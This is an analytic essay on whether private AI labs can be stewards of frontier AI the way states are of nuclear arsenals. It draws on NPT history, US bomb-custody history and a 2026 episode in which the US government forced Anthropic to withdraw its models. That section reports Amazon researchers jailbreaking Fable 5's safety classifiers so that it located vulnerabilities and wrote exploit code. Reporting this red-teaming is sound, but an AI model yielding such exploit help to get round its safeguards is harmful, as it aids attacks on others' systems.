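# Private companies as custodians of frontier AI, compared with state-held nuclear arsenals

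## Nuclear weapons, great powers and the claim to stewardship

Nine states have nuclear weapons. In each, the state owns the warheads, and its officials guard them and decide whether to use them. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, has been developed mainly by private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. People in the field call these companies laboratories, or labs, although they are commercial firms. Training produces a file of learned numbers, called the model weights, and anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model.

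People often compare AI to nuclear technology. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, as an example for governing AI. Sam Altman and others at OpenAI have argued for an agency on that scale, and Bill Gates made the comparison in 2019. These examples come from *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers that rejects the comparison. It argues that AI has far more uses than nuclear fission, that it needs no scarce ingredient, like enriched uranium, that a few states could withhold, and that its strategic value grows gradually, whereas even a crude bomb changes a country's position at once.

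Nuclear weapons and frontier AI also differ in who holds them, which makes the comparison harder. Nuclear powers like to describe themselves as responsible holders of their arsenals, and it is unclear how that kind of claim applies when a company holds the dangerous technology.

Here, custody means physical or technical possession of a dangerous thing, together with the duty to keep it safe. One party can have custody while another owns the thing or has the authority to use it. Stewardship is more demanding, because a steward holds or controls something on behalf of others and has to answer to them for it.

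Nuclear specialists tend to use "stewardship" more narrowly. *Responsible Nuclear Sovereignty and the Future of the Global Nuclear Order* (Brixey-Williams and Ingram, 2017) draws on a London roundtable with an expert observer for each of the nine nuclear-armed states. It describes stewardship as the duty of care that comes with possessing weapons that threaten human existence. In practice, this means safety and security measures, a skilled workforce, a clear chain of command and an arsenal no larger than necessary. The paper also warns that governments are often overconfident about their own safety procedures, partly because they want to reassure their publics, and that stewardship on its own would probably entrench possession. For the comparison with AI, the important part of this definition is that the duty arises from having the weapons.

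### Duties that only some states have

Hedley Bull, a theorist of international relations, thought of states as forming a society, with no government above them but with shared rules and institutions that keep a degree of order. *The Great Powers and International Order*, a chapter of his book *The Anarchical Society* (1977), examines what the great powers are and what part they play in that order. As Alexander Astrov points out in an essay for E-International Relations, Bull's great powers are great "by right" as well as by capability. They manage their relations with one another to preserve the general balance of power, and they use their greater power over smaller states, together or alone. Bull called this great power management and counted it among the basic institutions of international society, alongside war, diplomacy and international law.

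A right of this sort depends on other people's agreement. The doctoral thesis *Great Powers and the International Nuclear Weapons Order* (Bates, 2025) collects the passages where Bull makes this point. Bull wrote that great powers have a "permanent problem" of winning and keeping other states' consent to their special role. In 1971 he called them "great responsibles", but by 1980 he was questioning this in an article titled "The Great Irresponsibles?"

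Whether that consent is freely given has been open to question for two centuries. Lord Castlereagh, Britain's foreign secretary at the Congress of Vienna, saw an advantage in consulting the smaller states because the great powers would get "a sort of sanction" for what they already meant to do, while keeping management in their own hands. When states met in 1945 to found the United Nations, the Australian foreign minister H. V. Evatt led a group that tried and failed to limit the veto of the Security Council's permanent members. *Great Powers in World Politics* traces the dispute to an unresolved tension between the equality of all sovereign states and the belief that order needs a few strong states with privileges.

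*Special Responsibilities* (Bukovansky, Clark, Eckersley and colleagues, 2012) applies the idea of special responsibilities to nuclear proliferation, climate change and global finance. A special responsibility is a duty that only some members of international society have. It usually brings matching privileges, and the others accept that the duty belongs to those members.

A special responsibility differs from both a general duty and a capability. Under the UN Charter, every state must refrain from the threat or use of force against another's territory, and no state gains rank by owing that duty. A country with reactors and good engineers might be able to build a bomb, but that ability alone gives it no office and no right that others must respect. The five permanent members of the Security Council do have a special responsibility. They carry a particular burden for international peace and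 have a veto to go with it, and the other UN members signed a charter that gave them both.

*Nuclear proliferation* (2012), a chapter by Bukovansky and colleagues, gives a reason why acceptance by others matters even when a powerful state can act without it. In its account, special responsibilities mediate between the legal equality of states and their very unequal strength. A powerful state cannot create such a role by announcing it. The role makes some kinds of action legitimate only once those to whom the claim is addressed recognize it. *Liberal internationalism, the practice of special responsibilities and evolving politics*, an article on the Security Council, defines responsibilities as the things for which others hold an actor accountable. On that definition, a responsibility that a state gives itself without anyone else's agreement is at most a private commitment.

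*What is 'a Great Power'?* (1988) argues that a great power needs neither formal recognition nor any leaning towards responsible behaviour, and defines it by a reputation for military strength that no other power significantly surpasses. This definition may well be right, but it leaves open whether a great power has duties that others recognize.

Stephen Walt, a Harvard scholar in the realist tradition, which explains world politics by power and self-interest, doubts in his review of *Special Responsibilities* that the United States and Russia cut their arsenals out of a sense of special duty. He suggests they might just have wanted to save money and steady their relations. He also thinks material capability remains the biggest single factor in whether a state can consider a special role. This is a stronger objection to the idea that responsibility motivates states than to the idea that some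 states have a special status with its own responsibilities. Walt grants that states wrote different obligations for different states into nuclear law.

### The two classes of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), divides its parties into nuclear-weapon states and all others. Article IX.3 defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. A state that builds nuclear weapons later cannot join them. The treaty entered into force in 1970, and the parties extended it indefinitely in 1995.

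| | Nuclear-weapon states | Non-nuclear-weapon states |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Must not transfer them, or control over them, to anyone, and must not help a non-nuclear state to get them (Article I) | Must not receive, make or seek help in making them (Article II) |
| Inspection | No duty under the treaty to accept IAEA safeguards | Must accept safeguards on all peaceful nuclear material (Article III) |
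| Civilian nuclear energy | Right to develop it, and a duty to co-operate with others (Article IV) | The same |
| Disarmament | Must pursue negotiations in good faith (Article VI) | The same |
| Amendments | Each of the five can block one (Article VIII.2) | Can block one only while sitting on the IAEA's Board of Governors |

The table doesn't list the five nuclear-weapon states' main privilege, which is having nuclear weapons, because no article grants it. Article II forbids these weapons to every other party, and the treaty has no matching ban for the five. On paper, Article VI gives every party the same disarmament duty. But only five of the states it addressed in 1968 had arsenals to negotiate away, and other states have treated the duty as falling chiefly on those five.

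The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers have not always been comfortable with that status. Bates notes that in May 1972, two years after the treaty came into force, the United States and the Soviet Union jointly declared that they claimed no "special rights or advantages in world affairs".

William Walker, a British scholar of nuclear politics, put legitimacy at the centre of his account of what he called nuclear order. In an article from 2000, which Bates quotes, he asked why only certain states should have the right to defend themselves with nuclear weapons, and how that could be consistent with the egalitarian principles of the United Nations. The order he described joined two systems, one in which the nuclear powers managed deterrence among themselves, and another in which the remaining states abstained from the bomb in return for security, economic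 and other benefits. Each system depended on the other, since abstainers would not keep abstaining if the nuclear powers behaved recklessly or treated their position as permanent. Walker later wrote of "responsible nuclear sovereignty", and he held that its supreme responsibility was to eliminate the weapons.

This order has survived considerable strain. *Building a Nuclear Order*, the Arms Control Association's review of Walker's history, describes the crises of 1973 to 1986, including India's nuclear test, worsening US–Soviet relations and the end of the SALT arms talks. The order's main mechanisms kept working, and the United States even tightened the rules of nuclear commerce. Walker also covers the years after the Cold War, when the technologies behind weapons of mass destruction became more accessible to non-state actors, and he treats possession by such actors as an added danger.

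The non-nuclear states complain that they kept their half of the bargain and the five did not. Brixey-Williams and Ingram reported in 2017 that the Non-Aligned Movement, a large grouping of mostly developing countries, was increasingly frustrated and engaging widely with plans for a treaty to ban nuclear weapons. The nuclear states reply that US and Russian arsenals have shrunk greatly and that Article VI sets no deadline. NTI's *Understanding the Text of the Treaty* supports them at least on the wording, since it interprets the preamble as making disarmament wait until international tension has eased.

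If other states grant privileges in exchange for responsibilities, a state that neglects the responsibilities ought to lose the privileges. Bates finds that international society has almost no means to enforce this. The League of Nations expelled the Soviet Union in 1939, after it invaded Finland, but the UN's founders wanted to keep the great powers in and gave each permanent member a veto it can use against its own expulsion. The NPT's amendment rule works in much the same way. If other states withdraw their approval, a great power loses some legitimacy and perhaps some goodwill, but it keeps its formal status.

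### Carrying the claim over to AI

In the nuclear case the state that claims the responsibility is also the holder of the weapon. The United States settled this early, when the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put the bomb and its essential materials under government ownership. Bates describes the whole nuclear order as one maintained "by and for states". Put that beside the private ownership of AI models and a short argument suggests itself:

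1. States' claims to be stewards of nuclear weapons rest on the fact that states hold the arsenals.
2. Companies, and not states, hold frontier AI.
3. So the claim to stewardship does not carry over from nuclear weapons to AI.

The second premise has the most evidence behind it. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Adam Segal writes that the ability to develop new models and the insight into their strengths and weaknesses lie primarily in the frontier laboratories. Private investment in AI in the United States also passed $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research and development in the 2025 fiscal year. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, but the gap is too wide for that to explain it.

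Even so, the premise is open to doubt. China also has frontier companies, but Segal says there is little question that the Communist Party is in command there and steers private effort towards the government's goals. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, so the company is only one holder among many. "Holding" a model is also ambiguous, since it might mean owning it, storing the weights, running it or deciding who may use it. A government that does none of the first three could still have a large say in who may use the model.

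There are more serious doubts about the first premise. Recognized standing means a role that others, above all states, accept as rightful and that carries definite rights and duties. Holding an arsenal is not enough to secure it. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all have nuclear weapons, but none of them can qualify as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. India never accepted this classification, and one of its diplomats, V. C. Trivedi, coined the phrase "nuclear weapons apartheid". Participants at the London roundtable disagreed about whether to judge a state's responsibility by its actions or by its legal commitments. Brixey-Williams and Ingram point out that this choice matters greatly in deciding whether a state outside the treaty can count as a responsible nuclear power.

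Stewardship may not require holding weapons. Article IX.3 defines a nuclear-weapon state by a test before 1967, so a state that dismantled its last warhead tomorrow would still qualify. Article III suggests this more strongly. It requires a non-nuclear state to accept safeguards on peaceful nuclear activities "within the territory of such State, under its jurisdiction", or under its control anywhere, with no exception for privately owned reactors. States have therefore already accepted nuclear duties for things they do not own, though these are duties to submit to inspection, which fall some way short of stewardship.

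The other cases in *Special Responsibilities* give mixed evidence on whether a state can have a special responsibility for something that private actors own. On climate change, the book argues that the United States has a duty to act because its large emissions helped cause the problem, it has the means to act, and acting would not impoverish its people. This argument does not require the US government to own the power stations and cars. In global finance, however, the special responsibility of the United States weakened, partly because the world came to rely more on markets and private financial firms, until it was no longer clear that any single actor was responsible.

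The reasoning also has a gap, because the conclusion follows only if holding the weapons is a state's only possible basis for claiming stewardship, and the first premise as worded doesn't establish that. A government might point to its power to make law, or to its duty to protect the people a model could harm. *Great power management in international society* (2016) traces how the functions of great powers have changed since the eighteenth century and spread from military security to newer kinds of threat, so a claim over AI would have precedents. It would still need to win acceptance in its own right, as the earlier extensions did.

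Even if the argument is sound, it does not give the role to companies. Bukovansky and colleagues would assign special responsibilities to "states and nonstate actors" that have the capability to do most for the people most at risk, which could include companies. Walt answers that few if any great powers behave this way, and nothing in his reasoning suggests that firms would do better. The literature on private authority, the ability of a non-state body to make decisions that others treat as binding or rightful, is relevant because a laboratory that has the weights and looks after them carefully is so far a custodian only in fact. To meet the test that Bull and his successors set for the great powers, it would still need others to accept it in the role.

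## What it means to hold a nuclear weapon or an AI model

Whether companies "hold" frontier AI depends on what holding it involves. American officials faced the same question about the atomic bomb. From 1946 to 1967, the armed forces wanted custody of the weapons that a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, looked after. In May 1948 the military side had to specify what custody would involve. *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), lists the duties. A custodian would account for every weapon and component, protect them in storage, inspect them and repair what it could. It would also bring them out for training and let scientists study them to improve the design.

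Custody of nuclear weapons does not include owning them or deciding to use them. Six powers either belong to custody or get confused with it: legal title, possession, the power to exclude others, the power to stop the weapon or model, authority to use it, and knowledge of how it works.

### Six powers that can come apart

Legal title is ownership that the law recognizes. Possession means physically having the thing or, for a computer file, having a copy on machines one controls. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* separated the two. It made all fissionable material in the United States, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium, the property of the Atomic Energy Commission, but allowed the commission to let a research laboratory possess some of it without holding title.

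The power to exclude is the ability to stop others from obtaining or using something. A person or institution can have this power without owning the thing or physically holding it. After 1946, uranium ore could stay in private ownership, but nobody could sell or deliver more than small quantities without a licence from the commission. The commission had to refuse the licence if it thought the transfer would harm the country's defence.

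The power to stop is the ability to keep a weapon or AI model from working, or to shut it down once it is running. Someone can have this power and almost no other. In the 1960s, state National Guard units manned dozens of American sites for Nike Hercules, an anti-aircraft missile with a nuclear warhead. The Guard could not have custody of the warheads because its members did not count as Defense Department employees. The regular Army therefore kept about six soldiers at each site to control the plug that armed the warhead. Those soldiers could prevent a launch, but they could not order one and did not run the missile. After a new law made the Guard's own technicians federal employees, the president let them take over in 1970.

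Authority to use a nuclear weapon or an AI model is the right to decide that someone will use it. The president has this authority over American nuclear weapons but does not physically hold any warheads.

Knowledge here means understanding a weapon or model well enough to build it, maintain it and predict how it will behave. In the late 1940s Norris Bradbury, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, argued that the bombs were too complicated for the armed forces to maintain. His scientists had the knowledge, but they did not own the bombs or decide about their use.

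### The American bomb

In July 1945 an Army general signed a receipt for the plutonium in the first test device, transferring the material from the scientists at Los Alamos to the Army. A year later Congress took the programme away from the Army. It rejected a bill that would have let serving officers help govern and run the new agency, and set up a commission of five full-time civilians, whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent. The commission became the sole owner of every plant able to make a bomb's worth of fissionable material in a reasonable time, and it took over the existing weapons. It could make more weapons only with the president's express consent, renewed at least once a year. The president could also direct it to deliver weapons to the armed forces.

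Congress controlled knowledge just as strictly. It classed all information about making or using atomic weapons as "restricted data" unless the commission judged it safe to publish. Anyone who passed on such data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty. Congress also barred patents on inventions useful only for weapons or for producing fissionable material, and required the inventors to report them.

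This control was very complete on paper, but when the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, briefed President Truman in April 1947, the country had about 13 bombs, all unassembled, and no competent team to put them together.

The armed forces wanted custody of the finished weapons. General Brereton, who chaired the committee that linked the services to the commission, wrote in November 1947 that the forces could be ready at all times only with "actual custody of the completed weapons". The next year, General Kenneth Nichols argued that unity of command required a single line of authority from the president to the units that would fight. It had to cover their equipment as well as their orders, because divided authority could cause confusion. He also thought crews could rely on a weapon only if they had handled, assembled and repaired it themselves.

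Lilienthal replied that the armed services had no experience of storing or maintaining the bombs. Bradbury argued that custody and research belonged together, because regular inspection kept the weapons reliable and was also how skilled people found ways to improve them.

The Berlin crisis of 1948 put pressure on this position. The Soviet Union blockaded the city on 24 June, and around the same time Lilienthal conceded that the commission could not keep custody of weapons at overseas bases. Five days after that concession, Truman ordered B-29 bombers to England and West Germany, but the atomic bombs stayed in the United States. On 21 July James Forrestal, the first secretary of defense, asked Truman to order the transfer. Truman refused and announced that custody of atomic weapons was "the proper function of the civil authorities". In a letter to Forrestal, he also cited the link between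 custody and weapons research, the efficiency of the existing methods and the state of the world.

The Defense Department's history raises a fair objection to the appeal to civil authority. The National Security Act of 1947 had put the armed forces under a civilian secretary of defense, so military custody was arguably also a form of civilian control. Neither side disputed that the United States owned the bombs or that the president would decide on their use. They disagreed about who should hold the bombs and who should be kept from them, and many of their reasons concerned knowledge.

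Those reasons soon lost their force. By 1950, the commission had eleven people at a storage site code-named Baker, while the military had about 500, including two assembly teams of 77 and some 200 guards. The commission still had formal custody, but soldiers inspected and maintained the weapons under its supervision, and it had neither the staff nor a plan to do that work without them.

The transfer then happened in steps that depended as much on the weapon's parts as on the law. Early bombs had a removable nuclear core, so in 1950 Truman could send the rest of the weapon to bases abroad and to aircraft carriers while the commission kept the cores at home. In 1951 he released a small number of cores for Guam. By then, at least one commissioner had concluded that the commission's custody was "an empty concept".

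President Eisenhower released more cores from 1953, but in 1955 he kept the most powerful weapons, those above 600 kilotons, in the commission's custody even at military bases and aboard ships. This required sending civilian custodians to sea, which proved impractical. From 1956 the commission instead designated the commanding officers of the ships and bases as its custodians, so military officers held these weapons on behalf of a civilian agency.

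Eisenhower gave up this fiction in 1959 and gave the military custody of all weapons already deployed with its forces. By the mid-1960s the commission was scheduled to keep only about 1,800 finished weapons, roughly 6 percent of the stockpile, at storage sites the military owned. In July 1966 Glenn Seaborg, the commission's chairman, proposed transferring these weapons to the military as well, which would eliminate 36 posts and save $293,000 a year. President Johnson ordered the transfer in February 1967. By then the time for decisions had shrunk from hours to minutes, and a separate custodian made little sense for warheads already mounted on missiles in silos and submarines.

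The military came to have nearly the whole US nuclear stockpile but still could not use it without the president's authority, direct or delegated. The weapons provisions of the 1946 Atomic Energy Act concern who has the weapons and who may make them, as Wellerstein and Kelly (2018) point out in *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, although the Act is often cited as the legal basis for the president's power to order a nuclear strike. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) and the Congressional Research Service (CRS) agree that the president has this authority but differ on its basis. FAS, in *All the King's Weapons*, finds the first written statement of the authority in NSC-30, a National Security Council paper of 1948, and regards it as resting largely on policy tradition. The CRS *Defense Primer* (2024) treats it as inherent in the president's constitutional role as commander in chief.

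NATO's arrangements made the categories harder to keep apart. From the late 1950s the United States stored warheads in Europe for its allies' aircraft and missiles, and American law required it to keep custody of them. Officials interpreted custody as enough control that getting a weapon without authorization would require "an act of force." The host country guarded the site against attack, and an American custodian controlled the warhead.

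In 1960 the congressional committee that oversaw atomic energy asked how much custody the United States kept over a warhead once it was mounted on an allied fighter. Its acting chairman, Chet Holifield, accepted that the United States had custody while the plane was on the ground, but not "after the wheels are up". Senator Clinton Anderson thought custody became joint as soon as the warhead was loaded. The Defense and State Departments disagreed with both of them.

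Some longer-range missiles needed both an allied and an American key to launch. The Defense Department admitted that control of these missiles was joint, but argued that the American custodian had full possession of the warhead because the custodian could block a launch. It seems a stretch to treat the power to block a launch as possession. The same reasoning could appeal to anyone with an off switch for an AI model on somebody else's computers.

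### A frontier model

Ownership of the weights is fairly simple. An American company that trains a model at its own expense treats the weights as its property, and Congress has passed no law making them government property, as it did for plutonium. Rights to the training data are less clear. Grogan (2026) notes in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, a single-author preprint, that developers rely on web pages and books whose use is being disputed in court in several countries. Losing such a case could cost a developer a lot of money, but it would not give the state ownership of the model.

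Possession is more spread out, because the developers depend on other companies' data centres. Grogan describes two blocs, one in which OpenAI relies on Microsoft's cloud and another in which Anthropic relies on Amazon's and Google's. The hosts are also investors. By his figures, Microsoft has put about $13 billion into OpenAI, and Amazon has put $8 billion into Anthropic. Amazon's cloud business is also Anthropic's "primary cloud and training partner". Anthropic's weights may therefore sit on Amazon's machines, much as the commission's last bombs sat in the military's storage sites.

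Unlike nuclear cores, model weights can be copied. When Truman released cores for Guam, the Atomic Energy Commission had fewer left. A laboratory that puts its weights on a host's servers, or gives them to a government agency, still has them. Each copy means another party holds the weights and there is another place to steal them from.

Most customers use an AI model without possessing a copy. They send requests to a server, and the developer can refuse any of them access. Segal thinks the companies could cut weaker states off from models or computing power in a quarrel over taxes or content rules. This power is more limited when the customer can retaliate, as the Pentagon could in its dispute with Anthropic in early 2026.

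A developer can stop a model by closing access to it or shutting down the servers, and a cloud host can presumably shut down machines that it runs. Neither can do much about a copy on someone else's hardware. Grogan bases a recommendation on this, arguing that a government with the weights on its own machines can use the capability on its own terms because no supplier can withdraw it. This argument does not depend on his wider, contestable thesis that training ever larger models no longer gives the leading laboratories a lasting advantage.

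He may be too quick to call the result "command." A government that had the weights but little understanding of them would face the problem Bradbury saw in 1948. It would have the model but still need other people to test, maintain and improve it.

Segal writes that the leading AI laboratories understand the technology better than regulators do, so governments may be unprepared for sudden gains in capability or unaware of serious weaknesses. But the laboratories' own understanding is also incomplete. Segal acknowledges that it is difficult to estimate how and when new capabilities will emerge. Developers also often cannot trace why a model gave a particular answer, whereas Bradbury's staff could take a bomb apart and explain what each piece was for.

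The two technologies differ most in who has the authority to use them. A decision to use a nuclear weapon is rare, and one person makes it. A very large number of people use an AI model throughout the day, each by their own decision. The useful question about a model is therefore who sets the terms of use, rather than who may order it. For most customers, the developer sets those terms.

Companies have so many of these powers partly because they paid for the models. According to Grogan, Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026, about nine times what the US government spent on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. The ratio is rough because the federal figure leaves out defence spending. In the same month, OpenAI researchers quoted by Segal thought it plausible that private spending on advanced AI exceeded the military research budgets of nearly every country, though OpenAI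 has some interest in giving that impression. In the nuclear case, the government had already paid for the plants, the material and the weapons before it passed a law about who should own them.

### Chinese laboratories under Party direction

China's frontier models also come largely from companies. Grogan lists DeepSeek, which grew out of the investment firm High-Flyer, along with Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and Zhipu AI, which has its roots at Tsinghua University. The state's relation to these companies is different, however. Segal describes a decade of "military-civil fusion", a policy of quickly moving technologies with both civilian and military uses to the People's Liberation Army. The Party sets the long-term strategy, though he adds that the interests of the companies and the state do not always overlap.

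This is reasonable evidence that the Party influences what the companies work on and who benefits, but much weaker evidence that it controls any particular model. Setting a strategy does not transfer ownership, and Segal gives no example of officials taking possession of a company's weights or ordering a model shut down. A government with so much leverage over its companies could probably get a model withdrawn, but it would be using its power over the owner, which would work only while the owner controlled the model. Several Chinese laboratories publish their weights, and after that neither the company nor the Party can recall the copies that others have downloaded.

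| Power | American nuclear weapon since 1967 | American frontier model with unpublished weights | Chinese frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal title | The US government | The developer | Normally the developer |
| Possession | The armed forces | The developer and its cloud hosts | The developer and its hosts, plus anyone with a copy if the weights are public |
| Power to exclude | The armed forces, backed by federal law | The developer, and hosts over their own machines | The developer under Party direction, but nobody once the weights are public |
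| Power to stop | The president and the military chain of command | The developer, and hosts over their own machines | The developer, probably also the Party through pressure on it, but nobody for copies held elsewhere |
| Authority to use | The president | The developer sets terms and customers decide within them | The developer sets terms within the Party's goals, but cannot enforce them on every copy |
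| Knowledge | Government-funded weapons laboratories and trained military staff | Mainly the developer | Mainly the developer, plus outsiders who study published weights |

The first column is the only one in which every power belongs to the state or to people who work for it. The Chinese column is the least certain because the Party influences several of the powers but does not clearly hold any of them.

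### Companies also ran the bomb plants

This arguably makes the bomb look more like a government product than it was. Du Pont built the plutonium plant at Hanford and was its first operator, and Union Carbide ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge. Congress kept this arrangement in 1946 by letting the Atomic Energy Commission hire contractors to produce fissionable material in plants the commission owned. The contractors' employees handled the plutonium every day and knew more about making it than most officials did.

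Under its contract, a contractor had to report on its work, submit to frequent inspections, obey the commission's safety and security rules, and get permission before subcontracting. It could not let anyone see restricted data until the Federal Bureau of Investigation had investigated that person's character and loyalty. The president decided each year how much material the plants would produce. The commission kept title to all of it, and the contractor had no say in what happened to the bombs.

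A laboratory that sells AI services to the Pentagon is also a contractor, but on nearly opposite terms. It designed, paid for and owns the product, and it sells much the same thing to other customers. The government buys the use of the product but has none of the powers it reserved at Hanford.

The government could rely on private staff and expertise and still control the bomb because it kept ownership of the weapons, the power to exclude others from them, and the authority to use them. A government that wanted similar control over AI would not need to replace the engineers with civil servants.

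### Whether a model is more like a reactor

Civil nuclear power complicates the view that state ownership is essential. The 1946 Act left almost no room for private power stations. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Congress allowed others to use government property, as long as the government regulated that use for the sake of defence and public safety. Companies could now own and run reactors under licence, but the enriched uranium and plutonium in them, which the law called special nuclear material, still belonged to the United States.

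Ten years later Congress dropped this requirement as well, allowing a private company to own both the reactor and the fuel. According to the notes to the US Code reproduced by CustomsMobile, Congress struck out the clause giving the United States title to special nuclear material in licensed facilities, along with its earlier finding that such title was essential to the common defence and security. The text of the Code on GovInfo, the federal publishing service, dates the law to 26 August 1964.

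The American government once considered ownership of nuclear material vital to national security, but later decided that licences were enough. In several ways, an AI model is more like a nuclear reactor than a bomb. A company owns it and sells its output to the public, and the worries include accidents and theft as well as deliberate attack.

But the reactor is easier to separate from the weapon. Ordinary power-station fuel is not enriched enough for a bomb, although spent fuel contains plutonium and has to be monitored for that reason. Congress relied on a similar separation in 1946, when it told the commission never to give one applicant enough material to build a weapon. It is hard to see where to draw such a line in a model, because the same weights that help a programmer find a flaw in her own software also help an intruder find one in somebody else's. A thief can also copy a model and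 leave the original running, which is not possible with a power station.

When the commission began to license private reactors, it had been running the country's nuclear programme for years and employed people who understood the technology. An agency licensing frontier models today would start out knowing less than the companies that build them. A government could reduce this practical obstacle by hiring experts and insisting on access, as the commission did with its contractors.

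The United States has no federal licence for training or running a frontier model, but it could adopt an arrangement like the one for reactors. The reactor comparison also makes it look less important that the government doesn't own the models. When Congress gave up ownership of reactor fuel, it kept the power to decide who could have the fuel and on what conditions. The government has not yet established a general power of that kind over frontier AI.

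## Whether a state can be steward of AI it does not own

A government that licenses private reactors controls material that belongs to somebody else. If the same can work for AI, a state could be the steward of models that companies own and run. The definition of stewardship allows this, since it covers things that a steward controls without holding them. The argument goes like this:

1. To be steward of something that another party holds, a state needs rightful authority over that party, the power to stop it, enough knowledge to judge when to stop it, and a practice of acting for others as well as for itself.
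2. A state can have all four over a private company without owning the company or its product.
3. So a state can be steward of AI that it does not own.

A bank supervisor is something like a steward of banks the state does not own. It can close a failing bank under a statute, after reading the bank's books, to protect depositors. Frontier AI is a harder case because the companies know more than the officials do and the people a model could harm live all over the world.

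A state can also meet some of these conditions but not others. A government with power but no authority is merely stronger than the company. If it has both but cannot tell a dangerous model from a safe one, it will stop the wrong things. A government that does all of this well, but only for its own citizens, is doing the ordinary job of a national government. The nuclear powers claim to do more than that when they call themselves responsible.

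The best test of the argument so far came in June 2026, when the US Department of Commerce used export law to force a company to withdraw its two most capable models for 18 days.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two products share one underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, who use it to defend computer systems. Fable went to the general public, with safeguards that included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block a request or an answer if it looks like help with an attack. The safety of the public release therefore depended on how well the safeguards worked.

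Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned release, and the government did not object, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). American officials and Britain's AI Security Institute had also helped test the safeguards before launch.

That week researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud hosts, found a way round some of Fable's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. It got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott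 Bessent. He did so the same day, and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every laboratory's frontier models. By Axios' count, at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat* relays a different account of how the warning came about, from a Politico report in which a person familiar with the discussions said the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. If so, officials were already looking for problems, and Jassy's call was less accidental than Amazon's side suggested.

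Officials spent much of Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Anthropic's side says the company received a call at 1 p.m. Washington time that gave it 90 minutes to take both models down but no details of the threat. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, joined three calls with Bessent, commerce secretary Howard Lutnick and other officials, and argued that they had misunderstood the problem. At 5.21 p.m. the company received a letter from Lutnick.

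Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. American export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. The order therefore covered a user in Toronto, a French student in Boston and many of Anthropic's own engineers. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

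This order still allowed American citizens to use the models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer by about 10 p.m. Its older models stayed available.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly his AI "czar", gave the government's side in a post. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports him as saying that a partner both sides trusted had found the jailbreak, and that Amodei had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* adds that Sacks wanted the restriction to end once Anthropic had patched the flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), however, says the jailbreak essentially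 consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws, and that other public models could do the same.

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June. Lutnick made the first concession on 26 June, in a second letter described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the licence requirement on Mythos for organizations on an approved list and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the list at over 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, and Fable stayed offline.

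He lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Mythos was again available only to trusted partners. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government to restore Mythos to the wider group of American and foreign Glasswing partners.

The terms are only partly public. Lutnick's second letter mentions a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, but gives no details. Anthropic says that it trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. It also promised to give the government earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary standard for the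 industry. None of this explains how the department's concern about foreign users was resolved. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) also found this unclear.

### Was the authority rightful?

The US government plainly has some authority over an American company. It is less plain that export law gave it authority to do this.

Lutnick relied on two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. One allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other lets the Commerce Department tell a company by letter that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights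 or source code, as controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that a foreigner's use of software on a remote server is not an export. A bill to extend export law to remote access passed the House in January 2026, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover such access.

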